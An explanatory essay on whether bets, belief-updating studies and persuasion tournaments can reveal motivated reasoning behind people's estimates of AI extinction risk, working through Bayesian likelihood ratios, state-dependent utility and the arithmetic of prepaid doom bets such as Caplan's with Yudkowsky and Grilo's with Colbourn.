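# Bets, belief updating and persuasion tournaments as tests for motivated reasoning about AI risk

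## What a test for motivated belief has to show

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning well, and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Pessimists, whose p(doom) is high, and sceptics, whose p(doom) is low, disagree about how AI will develop and how well people can control it. Each side also suspects that the other believes what suits it. Proposed ways to check include offering a bet, watching how someone responds to good and bad news, and having opponents consider each other's best arguments.

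A p(doom) means little without an outcome and a deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He meant future systems, and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters, asks about a milder outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its expert panel puts the chance at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median forecast of four leading AI models is 6% by 2050 and 12.3%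 by 2100. Hubinger's figure is therefore at least five times the panel's figure for 2050, although his outcome is much worse and his deadline is about fourteen years earlier.

The outcome a probability refers to can also change when others repeat it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute cites the same 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a much stronger claim.

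People can judge most forecasters by their record of hits and misses, without asking about their motives. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory method when the forecast is that everyone will die. People are therefore left to examine the forecaster.

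### The accusation and what it runs together

Hubinger's post immediately drew accusations of motivated reasoning. According to Axios, many readers took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Essays such as *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* add that nothing could count against the pessimists' case. Sceptics are accused of the opposite bias, on the grounds that AI developers gain from playing the risk down because their profits and standing depend on the public seeing them as makers of marvellous tools. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September argument, made a similar point about reassuring public statements. He told Axios that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and voice more fear in private.

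Such accusations are usually about motivated reasoning, which is forming or keeping a belief because of what one wants to be true, or wants to be seen to believe, rather than because of the evidence. The usual source is Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda defines a motive as any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she separates the goal of being accurate from "directional" goals, where the person wants one particular conclusion. The quarrel about AI concerns directional goals. Kunda argues that a person with such a goal searches memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, builds a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and does not notice that the search was one-sided. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well academically remembers more past successes than failures.

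Kunda also argues that motivated reasoning has a limit. People give up the conclusion they wanted when they cannot make a reasonable case for it, and strong arguments can force them to. This makes an accusation of motivated reasoning harder to test. Motivated pessimists and motivated sceptics will have respectable arguments ready, and they also give some ground to strong objections, so neither behaviour shows that someone's reasoning is unmotivated.

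The opposite of a motivated belief is an evidence-driven estimate, which would change if the evidence changed but not if only the holder's interests did. Many estimates fall between the two, and calling them all motivated hides their differences, so it helps to consider separately four explanations for an estimate that looks convenient for its holder.

A person is insincere if they do not hold the estimate they announce. The claim that AI companies hype the danger to raise their valuations is a claim of insincerity, and so is Coxon's claim about toned-down interviews. Axios' writers judged company insiders sincere because the insiders had sounded more and more frightened over months of conversations. That is decent evidence against a marketing stunt, but it doesn't count against self-deception, because a self-deceived person sounds just as frightened in private.

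Self-deception is motivated reasoning in the strict sense, because the person believes the number and the motive causes the belief. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe how this feels to the person. She cites experiments in which people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views. Telling them to be objective made no difference, so sincerely trying to be fair is not much of a defence. The bias went away when the experimenters had them consider how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result.

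People can be badly wrong about AI risk without wanting any particular answer to be true. When they test a hypothesis, they tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they like it. Someone who asks how AI could kill everybody will think of ways it could, and someone who asks whether AI resembles earlier technologies will think of resemblances.

Two careful people can also reach very different estimates because they start from different assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If two people accept both figures and assume, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, one who thinks rapid progress 90% likely will estimate the risk at 9.2%, and one who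 thinks it 10% likely will estimate it at 2.8%. An onlooker could take either of them for a partisan, even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

Differences in whom people trust can also explain results that look like motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath, reviewing research on public opinion in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), argue that the data fit the theory that people reject unwelcome information no better than the theory that they try to be accurate but differ over what counts as credible evidence. Kunda recounts that critics raised the same objection in the 1970s, showing that prior beliefs could explain every result psychologists had attributed to motives. She thought later experiments had answered them. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, also finds the evidence for motives compelling, but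 describes the debate as far from settled.

### Why a motive is not enough

Motives are easy to name for any position on AI. Pessimists may want to be proved right, or to stay in good standing with friends who share their fears. Sceptics may own shares in AI companies. Many pessimists also hope that AI will cure diseases and perhaps ageing, which gives them a reason to want the danger to be small. Nearly the same explanations could be given for views on nuclear war or climate change. An explanation that fits so many cases, and beliefs in either direction, does little to explain why someone holds a particular view.

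Rigoli's model shows that a person can have a motive for a belief without that motive explaining why they hold it. He treats belief as an unconscious decision in two stages. First the mind estimates how probable each hypothesis is, given the evidence. Then it weighs the value of accepting each hypothesis, if true and if false, and the hypothesis with the higher expected value becomes the conscious belief. In his example, the evidence gives dramatic climate change a probability of only 20%, but accepting it has a value of 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the rival hypothesis has an expected value of only 2, so the person believes in dramatic climate change even though their own evidence makes it unlikely. If the evidence instead gave a probability of 90% and the rival stayed at 2, the expected value would rise to 9.2 and the person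 would hold the same belief. They would still have the same motive, but it would no longer explain the belief, because somebody with no stake in the matter would believe the same thing.

Motivated reasoning also varies from question to question. In the model behind *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), someone generally prone to motivated reasoning can still treat the evidence correctly on a question that does not evoke it. An accuser therefore has to show that a person's estimate would have been different if that person had no stake in the answer. Nobody can observe this directly, but one can look for situations in which motivated and evidence-driven people would behave differently.

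### Bayes' rule and the worth of a test

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact measure of how useful such a situation is. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that a person's belief is motivated rather than evidence-driven. The posterior odds are those odds updated on the result. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the belief is motivated, divided by its probability if the belief is evidence-driven. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

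Suppose someone offers pessimists a bet on extinction, and that 98% of motivated pessimists and 95% of evidence-driven pessimists would refuse it (the numbers are invented). A refusal would then be weak evidence of motivated reasoning, with a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a given pessimist was motivated should raise that to only 50.8% after a refusal. Accusers tend to leave out the 95% figure, and the next section explains why it might be that high.

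An acceptance would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, which lowers the observer's probability that the person is motivated from 50% to about 29%. But only about 3.5% of these imaginary pessimists ever accept. Repeating the offer hardly helps either. To reach odds of ten to one that somebody is motivated, the observer would need about 74 independent refusals from that person, and the refusals of someone with a standing reason to refuse aren't independent, because that same reason produces all of them.

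The test is no more informative about sceptics. If 97% of motivated sceptics and 96% of evidence-driven ones would take the other side of the bet, their willingness has a likelihood ratio of 1.01 and doesn't prove good faith. A result that 60% of motivated people and 15% of evidence-driven people would produce has a ratio of 4, and would raise an observer's probability that someone is motivated from 50% to 80%. These numbers are also invented, but the comparison holds because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour is in one group than in the other, not on how suspicious it looks.

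Experimenters can sometimes push the groups apart by design. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, starts from Bayes' rule for a single reasoner and adds a term for the motive. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, it reads:

log odds after the news = log odds before + weight of the evidence + (susceptibility × motive)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, susceptibility is zero and the last term vanishes. The equation also shows how the four explanations differ. People with different starting assumptions differ in the first term, or in how much weight they give a source. Honest error is a mistake about that weight, and self-deception is the motive term. Insincerity does not appear in the equation, because an insincere person forms one belief and states another. Thaler points out that measuring two people's beliefs only once cannot show which term explains their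 disagreement.

He solved this by making the weight of the evidence exactly zero. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions about topics such as crime and immigration, each giving a number that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message that the true answer was above or below their number. The source either always told the truth or always lied, and participants had to judge which. Because they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message was evidence about the source, and a Bayesian would have judged it the same way after either one. The participants instead thought messages that favoured their own political party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it, and the effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics.

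This is about as clean as evidence of motivated reasoning gets, because someone guided only by the evidence would not update. Its use in the argument about AI is limited, though, because the 9 points are an average across a group and don't show that any particular person's reasoning was motivated. The design also needs questions with known answers, since the truthful source has to know the truth, and nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone. Researchers could use it on related questions that can be checked, such as how fast AI systems have improved so far.

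People have used three rougher kinds of test for p(doom) itself. Bets test whether people will put money behind the number they announce, which bears most directly on insincerity. Studies of belief updating test whether people move equally far after welcome and unwelcome evidence of the same strength. In a persuasion tournament, forecasters who disagree exchange arguments and forecasts over a long period, and the organisers look at whether anyone changes their estimate after hearing the other side's best case.

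## Why a direct bet on extinction cannot reveal a probability

The idea that a bet can show what someone believes comes from Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician. In works published in the 1930s, both treated a person's probability for an event as the odds at which that person would bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The ticket is worth £30 on average to someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. They should buy it for anything less than £30 and sell it for anything more, so the price at which they switch from buying to selling shows their probability.

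The same reasoning works for stakes and winnings. Someone who stakes an amount s to win an amount w will gain w with probability p and lose s with probability 1 − p, so the bet is worth taking if

p × w > (1 − p) × s

At a probability of 30%, staking £30 to win £70 breaks even on average. De Finetti also showed why a person's betting prices should obey the laws of probability. Someone who would pay £40 for a ticket on rain and £70 for a ticket on dry weather would spend £110 on a pair that pays £100 whatever happens.

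Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040 at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The sceptic offers to sell, for £10, a ticket that pays £100 if extinction happens. The ticket's expected payout is £20 at the pessimist's probability and £1 at the sceptic's, so buying it should gain the pessimist £10 on average and selling it should gain the sceptic £9. Both seem to have reason to trade, so accusers conclude that a pessimist who declines doesn't really believe the 20%.

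That conclusion assumes that money makes people honest about what they believe, and that a pound is worth as much to them whether or not the event happens. Experiments only partly support the first assumption, and the second fails completely for extinction.

### What payment does to partisan answers

The best evidence that stakes reduce bias in people's beliefs comes from surveys that pay for correct answers, which amounts to offering a bet people can win but not lose. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked representative samples of Americans about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. The survey was completed by 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. George W. Bush was president, so errors that made the economy look better generally suited Republicans, and errors that made it look worse suited Democrats. The researchers measured bias as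 the share of answers that were wrong in the direction that suited the respondent's party, minus the share that were wrong in the other direction. Among unpaid partisans, the shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Among partisans randomly chosen to earn $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the bias was 6.1 points. The drop of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so its exact size is uncertain.

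*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result from two further experiments, one in a national survey in 2008 and one in an online sample in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers shrank the gap between Republicans and Democrats by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when the experimenters also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Evidently, some partisans who didn't know the answer had been guessing in their side's favor, since a wrong guess had no penalty.

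The economist Bryan Caplan, who has long argued that weak incentives are a major cause of political irrationality, welcomed these experiments in a 2013 blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. If he is right, asking people to bet on AI risk should make their estimates more sober as well as more honest.

However, Prior and colleagues also found that reducing bias didn't require money. In 2008 they gave a third group no payment, only an on-screen message that it was really important to answer as accurately as possible. Bias was 9.9 points with neither treatment, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. The message can hardly have changed what people had learned about the economy over the previous years. It more likely stopped them from treating a factual question as a chance to support their party. Prior and colleagues call answering in this partisan way "motivated responding" and distinguish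 it from motivated information processing, in which people dismiss unwelcome evidence and so never come to believe it.

Their results also suggest that politically knowledgeable people cheer most. Among people who received neither payment nor message, bias rose with general political knowledge, and either one removed that link. People who state a p(doom) in public tend to be well informed and to have a side, so cheering by both camps may explain some of the difference between published estimates.

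Researchers still dispute how much of a typical partisan gap is cheering. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on later research in the *American Journal of Political Science* which concluded that partisan disagreements about facts mostly reflect genuine differences in belief. Even in Prior and colleagues' data, about half of the bias remained when respondents were paid. Those questions had known answers, many of which respondents had met before or could work out. Payment can encourage people to report a fact they half know, but nobody yet knows whether AI will cause extinction.

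### What payment does to wishful thinking

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested how payment affects people who have a reason to fool themselves. In their first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In each round, one tilt was dangerous. If that tilt had appeared, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, so participants did best by being accurate. They were right 72.3% of the time when the tilt was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous. Each tilt was the dangerous one in some rounds, so a general tendency to answer "left" or "right" cannot explain the difference.

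Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found differences of 4 to 17 points. Across all four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones.

The researchers varied the reward for accuracy from €1 to €20 in the laboratory, and by as much as 200 times online, from £0.05 to £10. In the first three experiments, the larger reward did not reduce wishful thinking. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 points with a bonus of £8. Participants offered more money took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate.

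The laboratory participants also stated how confident they were in each answer, under a payment rule that works much like a bet. The computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. Participants whose stated confidence was at least that high won a prize if their answer was right. Those whose confidence was lower won the prize with a percentage chance equal to the number drawn. Under this rule, people maximise their chance of winning by stating their true confidence. The bias in these statements was about as large as the bias in the answers, which suggests that participants really believed the comforting answer and acted on that belief when money was at stake.

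The larger bonus did reduce wishful thinking for some people in the fourth experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Anyone willing to count could be nearly certain of the answer. The bonus reduced wishful thinking among the 154 people who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 214 who never counted. The 36 who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias under either bonus. People chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that money reduces self-deception only when it leads people to collect better evidence.

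Estimating p(doom) is more like judging the flashed patch than judging the dots. A large stake might make someone read more about AI, but reading doesn't settle how likely doom is the way counting settles which colour is in the majority. Older evidence on stakes is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues recount that Simmons and Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accuracy, yet the fans remained overoptimistic about their own teams, while Zimmermann found that payment reduced self-serving errors of memory.

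In these experiments, people who dreaded an outcome were less likely to recognise signs of it. This bias towards comfort matches the charge against sceptics more closely than the charge against pessimists, whose supposed motive is to be right or to belong. Still, the experiments show that self-deception can persist even when people are offered a bonus large enough to make them try harder.

### Whom a bet can expose

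A bet can test whether people believe the probability they state, but not whether they reached it through motivated reasoning. Suppose three people each announce a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040, and each can pay £10 for a ticket worth £100 if it does. Assume for now that money would keep its value. The first person privately believes 2%, so expects to lose £8 by buying and has a reason to refuse. The second has evidence that supports only 5% but has talked themselves into 30%. The third reached 30% by weighing the evidence fairly. The second and third both expect to gain £20. They will buy and refuse at the same prices, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and their bets cannot show which of them is self-deceived.

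The same is true of sceptics. An AI executive who says 1% in interviews but privately believes 20% would expect to lose £10 by selling the ticket. An executive who has come to believe the 1% because their fortune depends on it would happily sell.

A long series of bets on football or elections can reveal self-deception, because biased bettors lose money over time, but such a series is impossible for extinction.

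Stakes also have to be large to expose insincerity. If a public reputation for worrying about AI, or for not worrying, is worth thousands of pounds to someone, they have good reason to accept an expected loss of £8 to keep it.

### When money is worth nothing

The fifth of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments suggests a deeper problem with stakes. When the patterns brought gains instead of losses, participants leaned slightly towards pessimism, and were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern meant no gain. The researchers suggest that some were hedging, since by reporting the no-gain pattern they could at least earn the accuracy bonus if there was no gain. The effect was small and no longer statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, as one would expect if the others were hedging. Answers given as a hedge don't show what people believe, because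 they depend on the outcome in which the money would be most useful.

A bet on extinction takes this to the limit. Let v(doom) be the value to the bettor of an extra pound if the catastrophe happens, and v(survival) its value if it doesn't. A pessimist who stakes s to win w should accept only if

p × w × v(doom) > (1 − p) × s × v(survival)

If a pound is worth as much after the catastrophe as it would be if the world survives, the two values cancel out and the ordinary betting rule applies. The winnings needed to make the bet worthwhile change quickly as the two values diverge. The table shows the winnings per £1 staked at which a pessimist breaks even, for three values of p and four ratios of the first value to the second.

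| p(doom) by the bet's deadline | Full value | One tenth | One hundredth | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £9 | £90 | £900 | No sum is enough |
| 50% | £1 | £10 | £100 | No sum is enough |
| 99% | £0.01 | £0.10 | £1.01 | No sum is enough |

The last column covers human extinction. If v(doom) is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero however large p and w are, while the right side is positive for anyone who is less than certain of doom. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99% should therefore refuse to stake £1 to win £1 trillion if it happens, and so should someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. An observer who inferred probabilities from their refusals would conclude that both put the risk at zero.

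The figure of 95% for how many evidence-driven pessimists would refuse such a bet is invented, and for this reason it is, if anything, too low. Some might accept for publicity or to make a point, but none would accept for the money.

Sceptics' willingness to take the other side is equally uninformative. The seller of the ticket keeps the stake if the world survives, and if it doesn't, nobody can collect the payout. The trade is profitable even for a seller who thinks doom is 99% likely, so a sceptic's public offer to sell bets on extinction is not evidence of confidence that the world will survive.

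For catastrophes short of extinction, the bias could go either way. The Forecasting Research Institute's outcome, in which AI kills at least 10% of people, could leave most people alive. Survivors might badly need money to buy food, in which case v(doom) is high and pessimists would bet as though their p(doom) were higher than it is. Or the currency might be worthless, and their bets would understate their p(doom). An observer can't tell which bias applies without knowing what the bettor expects money to buy afterwards.

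### The case of Mr Smith

The general problem is that money is worth more in some outcomes than in others, which economists call state-dependent utility. The classic statement of it is the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 collection. Aumann, a game theorist, was writing to a statistician who had proved in 1954 that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, one can represent them with a single set of probabilities and a single scale of value for money.

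Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through Aumann's example of Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Someone offers him bets on the result to find out what he thinks of her chances. In one version, he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but if she dies, nothing will matter to him any more, including money. He will therefore stake nothing on failure at any odds. His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and under Savage's method they imply that he is certain the operation will succeed.

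Milder reactions also make bets misleading. Suppose Mr Smith would enjoy each dollar half as much after his wife's death. He still thinks failure 50% likely, but he bets exactly like a man who thinks it one-third likely and whose enjoyment of money would not change. An observer could not detect the difference from his behaviour, because his choices again satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

Sometimes an observer can detect the problem from the choices themselves. In another version, grief would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that x dollars would be worth only the square root of x to him. He chooses between a bet on failure, which he thinks 50% likely, and a bet on another event, which he thinks 10% likely and which can occur only if she lives. For a prize of $100 he prefers the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is only 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on failure, because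 0.5 × √9 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is only 0.9. The event he seems to think more likely changes with the size of the prize, so the observer can tell that something other than belief affects his choices.

Choices depend only on the product of probability and value. A pessimist who puts extinction at 50% and expects a pound to keep a hundredth of its value if it happens makes the same bets as someone who puts it at about 1% and expects the pound to keep all of its value. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from observed choices is that someone who cares what they would receive if an event happened must think the event possible. So even a pessimist who staked money on extinction in the hope of gain would reveal only that their p(doom) is above zero.

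### What later theory can recover

Savage replied to Aumann that the example should treat "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead" as different consequences, so that the value of each no longer depends on whether she survives. Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires preferences about impossible arrangements, such as one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" even when the operation kills her. For AI, a pessimist would have to value a prize of "£100 and humanity survived" that arrives after human extinction.

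Drèze instead studied people who can influence the event they bet on. In his example, an archer who is paid $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, so his bets don't show how good he thinks his aim is. Drèze proposed building such influence into the theory and learning from how people use it, since the effort someone makes to bring about an outcome shows something about how much they value it. But the method requires a bettor who has some influence. Mr Smith has none over the surgery, and hardly anyone who argues about p(doom) can noticeably change the chance of extinction, except perhaps the leaders of a few AI companies and governments.

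Baccelli favours an approach from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, which supplements real choices with hypothetical ones in which the experimenter sets the probabilities. The experimenter might ask Mr Smith whether he prefers a 50% chance of "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with a 50% chance of "$0 and the operation has failed", or some other mixture. His answer doesn't depend on how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed, so a series of such answers shows how much he values money in each outcome. The experimenter can then divide that value out of his real bets to get his probability.

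This method recovers the beliefs of the cautious husband and of the one who would enjoy money half as much. It can't fully recover the beliefs of the husband to whom nothing would matter, because it would have to divide by the value of money to him if the operation failed, which is zero. It does show why he won't bet. If he is indifferent between "$100 and the operation has failed" and "$0 and the operation has failed", he refuses because the money would be worthless to him, and he needn't believe that failure is impossible. The same is true of a pessimist about extinction. Karni and Schmeidler's questions could show that a refusal to bet is no evidence of a low p(doom), but not whether the pessimist's probability was 5% or 95%.

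No experimenter can offer someone a real choice between a world in which humanity has certainly survived and one in which it has certainly died out, so people can only say which they would prefer. An insincere person can misstate these preferences just as they can misstate their p(doom), and betting was supposed to remove the need to take anyone's word. A test that relies on real money has to pay the pessimist while they can still spend it, as a prepaid bet does.

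## Bets in which the sceptic pays first

In a prepaid bet, the sceptic pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum on an agreed date if the world has survived. The economist Garett Jones, writing on the economics website Econlib in 2012, called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium at once and pays out only if things turn out fine. One of his readers mentioned an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky later made such a bet.

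### Three bets on human survival

Yudkowsky's opponent was Bryan Caplan, the economist who had welcomed the experiments on paying survey respondents for correct answers. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, unless an AI not aligned with human aims ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has killed 99% of people. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control.

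The second bet was about a hundred times larger. Vasco Grilo wanted to raise money for animal welfare by betting against somebody very worried about AI. He chose Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year over the next decade. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was at most five years away and would then have about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

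Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn or the heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. The debt depends only on whether they survive, not on whether AI kills them, so a nuclear war that killed Colbourn and all his heirs would also cancel it.

Colbourn is also the pessimist in the third bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250. Colbourn will owe Caplan $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The feed of Caplan's newsletter, *Bet On It*, dates the announcement to 21 April 2026. Caplan thought this bet was a much better deal than his first because he would double his money in under four years. He added that pessimists should prefer it too, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people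 expected.

### The pessimist's break-even point

Suppose the sceptic pays £1 now and the pessimist promises to repay £k after T years. Let p be the pessimist's probability that the world will end, as the bet defines it, before the deadline. The pessimist's expected repayment is £(1 − p)k.

To compare that with £1 today, one has to know how much the pessimist prefers money now to money later. Let r be the highest real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, that they would pay on a loan if they were sure the world would survive. The rate on the best loan they can get is a rough guide to it. At that rate, £1 today is worth as much to them as £(1 + r)^T at the deadline, so the bet is worth taking if

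(1 − p) × k < (1 + r)^T

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability, p*:

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / k

In the 2017 bet, k is 2 and T is about 13. At a real interest rate of 2%, £1 grows to £1.29 in 13 years, so the break-even probability p* is 1 − 1.29/2, or about 35%. Yudkowsky would expect to gain from the bet if he thought AI was more than 35% likely to end the world by 2030. The table gives p* for all three bets at three interest rates, and the rate at which p* falls to zero.

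| Bet | Years | p* at 2% | p* at 5% | p* at 10% | Rate at which p* is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 35% | 6% | Zero | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 46% | 40% | 29% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 29% | 21% |

Caplan described his two bets as having the same terms, but the second covers a shorter period, so it is worth taking only at a much higher probability of extinction. At a 5% interest rate, Yudkowsky needed to put the probability of extinction by 2030 at only 6% for his bet to be worth taking. Colbourn, who bet nine years later with the same deadline, needed to put it at 40%.

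The last column shows why a prepaid bet is partly a loan. Anyone willing to pay 5.5% real interest on a 13-year loan should have taken Yudkowsky's side, even if they thought extinction impossible. Caplan wrote that he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He allowed that it might still be a worthwhile way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record.

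iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* works through a similar case. A sceptic who pays $100 now for $200 in ten years has made a loan at 7.18%, with all the interest due at the end. Lenders already sell loans of roughly this shape, known as balloon loans, usually secured on land.

To infer a pessimist's p(doom) from such a bet, an observer therefore has to know the pessimist's r, which varies widely between people. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that some people care much less about the future than the present, or are bad at saving, so the 2017 terms were attractive to them regardless of their p(doom). Someone willing to borrow at 21% interest could have taken the 2024 bet even with a p(doom) of zero.

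Colbourn's stated beliefs fit the terms of his bet. He told Grilo's readers there was about a 50% chance that he would not have to repay because of doom. By Grilo's arithmetic, a gain of 10,000 now and a 50% chance of losing 20,000 later cancel out, and since Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, he should expect to lose a little. That calculation leaves out interest. At a 5% rate, he would break even if the chance of doom were 40%, so at about 50% he could expect a modest gain.

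Many pessimists, however, have a p(doom) well below these thresholds. Hubinger, for example, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at only somewhat above 10%. Someone who puts that risk at exactly 10% and whose r is 5% should promise at most £1.81 in ten years for £1 now, which is the same as borrowing at 6.1% a year. If they put the risk at 1%, they should promise at most £1.65, or 5.1% a year. Telling a p(doom) of 10% from one of 1% would thus mean detecting a difference of one percentage point in the interest people will pay on a ten-year loan, which is smaller than the differences that ordinarily arise from their need for cash.

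A higher repayment multiple makes the test stricter. One of Caplan's readers said he had given Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. If such AI arrived 20 years after the bet, Yudkowsky would break even at 5% interest with a 2.7% chance of having to pay. Accepting those terms for the money requires much more confidence that he won't have to pay than accepting Caplan's does. But it doesn't require a high p(doom), because Yudkowsky also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds superintelligent AI.

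### What the sceptic has to believe

The sceptic gives up whatever else they could have done with the money. Let g be the real return on their best alternative investment, and q the share of the promised repayment they expect to receive if the world survives. They should offer the bet if

q × k > (1 + g)^T

Grilo did this calculation before he agreed. He kept his investments in a fund of global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year after inflation. Over 3.67 years that would turn €1 into €1.20. The bet promised €2 for each €1, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment (1.20/2) to match the fund. He expected about 90%, which is a real return of roughly 17% a year.

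This condition doesn't depend on the sceptic's p(doom), so Grilo's one-in-ten-million estimate played no part in the sum. Extinction would wipe out Colbourn's debt and the value of Grilo's shares alike, so it cancels out of the comparison. Caplan said he would gladly have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect his winnings in any case.

So someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely but keeps their savings in shares should still take the sceptic's side of a bet like Grilo's. The sceptic's p(doom) matters only if they would otherwise have spent the money on something they could enjoy or use before the deadline. Several people who commented on Grilo's post also asked to bet against Colbourn, one for sums up to six figures. Another, who described themselves as concerned about AI, offered up to $10,000. A promised real return of about 21% a year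 would be expected to attract such offers, so they are little evidence of anyone's confidence in human survival.

The chance of default also affects which pessimists can bet. Suppose r and g are equal. A sceptic who expects to recover only the share q will insist on a k of at least (1 + g)^T / q. Putting that minimum into the pessimist's formula makes the interest terms cancel and leaves

p* = 1 − q

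If sceptics expect to lose 30% of what such borrowers owe them and set their terms to cover that loss, a pessimist who means to repay gains only if they put the probability of extinction by the deadline above 30%. An honest pessimist who puts it at 20% should refuse those terms, so refusing doesn't show whether a pessimist sincerely believes the 20%.

### Security for the debt

Sceptics have some reason to distrust a pessimist, who takes the money to use it before the end and may have nothing left if the end doesn't come. Econlib's article identified the pessimist's own trustworthiness as the obstacle to cashing in on a prediction of doom. One of Caplan's readers suggested in 2017 that Yudkowsky's credit risk was linked to how devoted he was to his view of AI. The people with the highest p(doom), who ought to be keenest to bet, may also be the riskiest to lend to.

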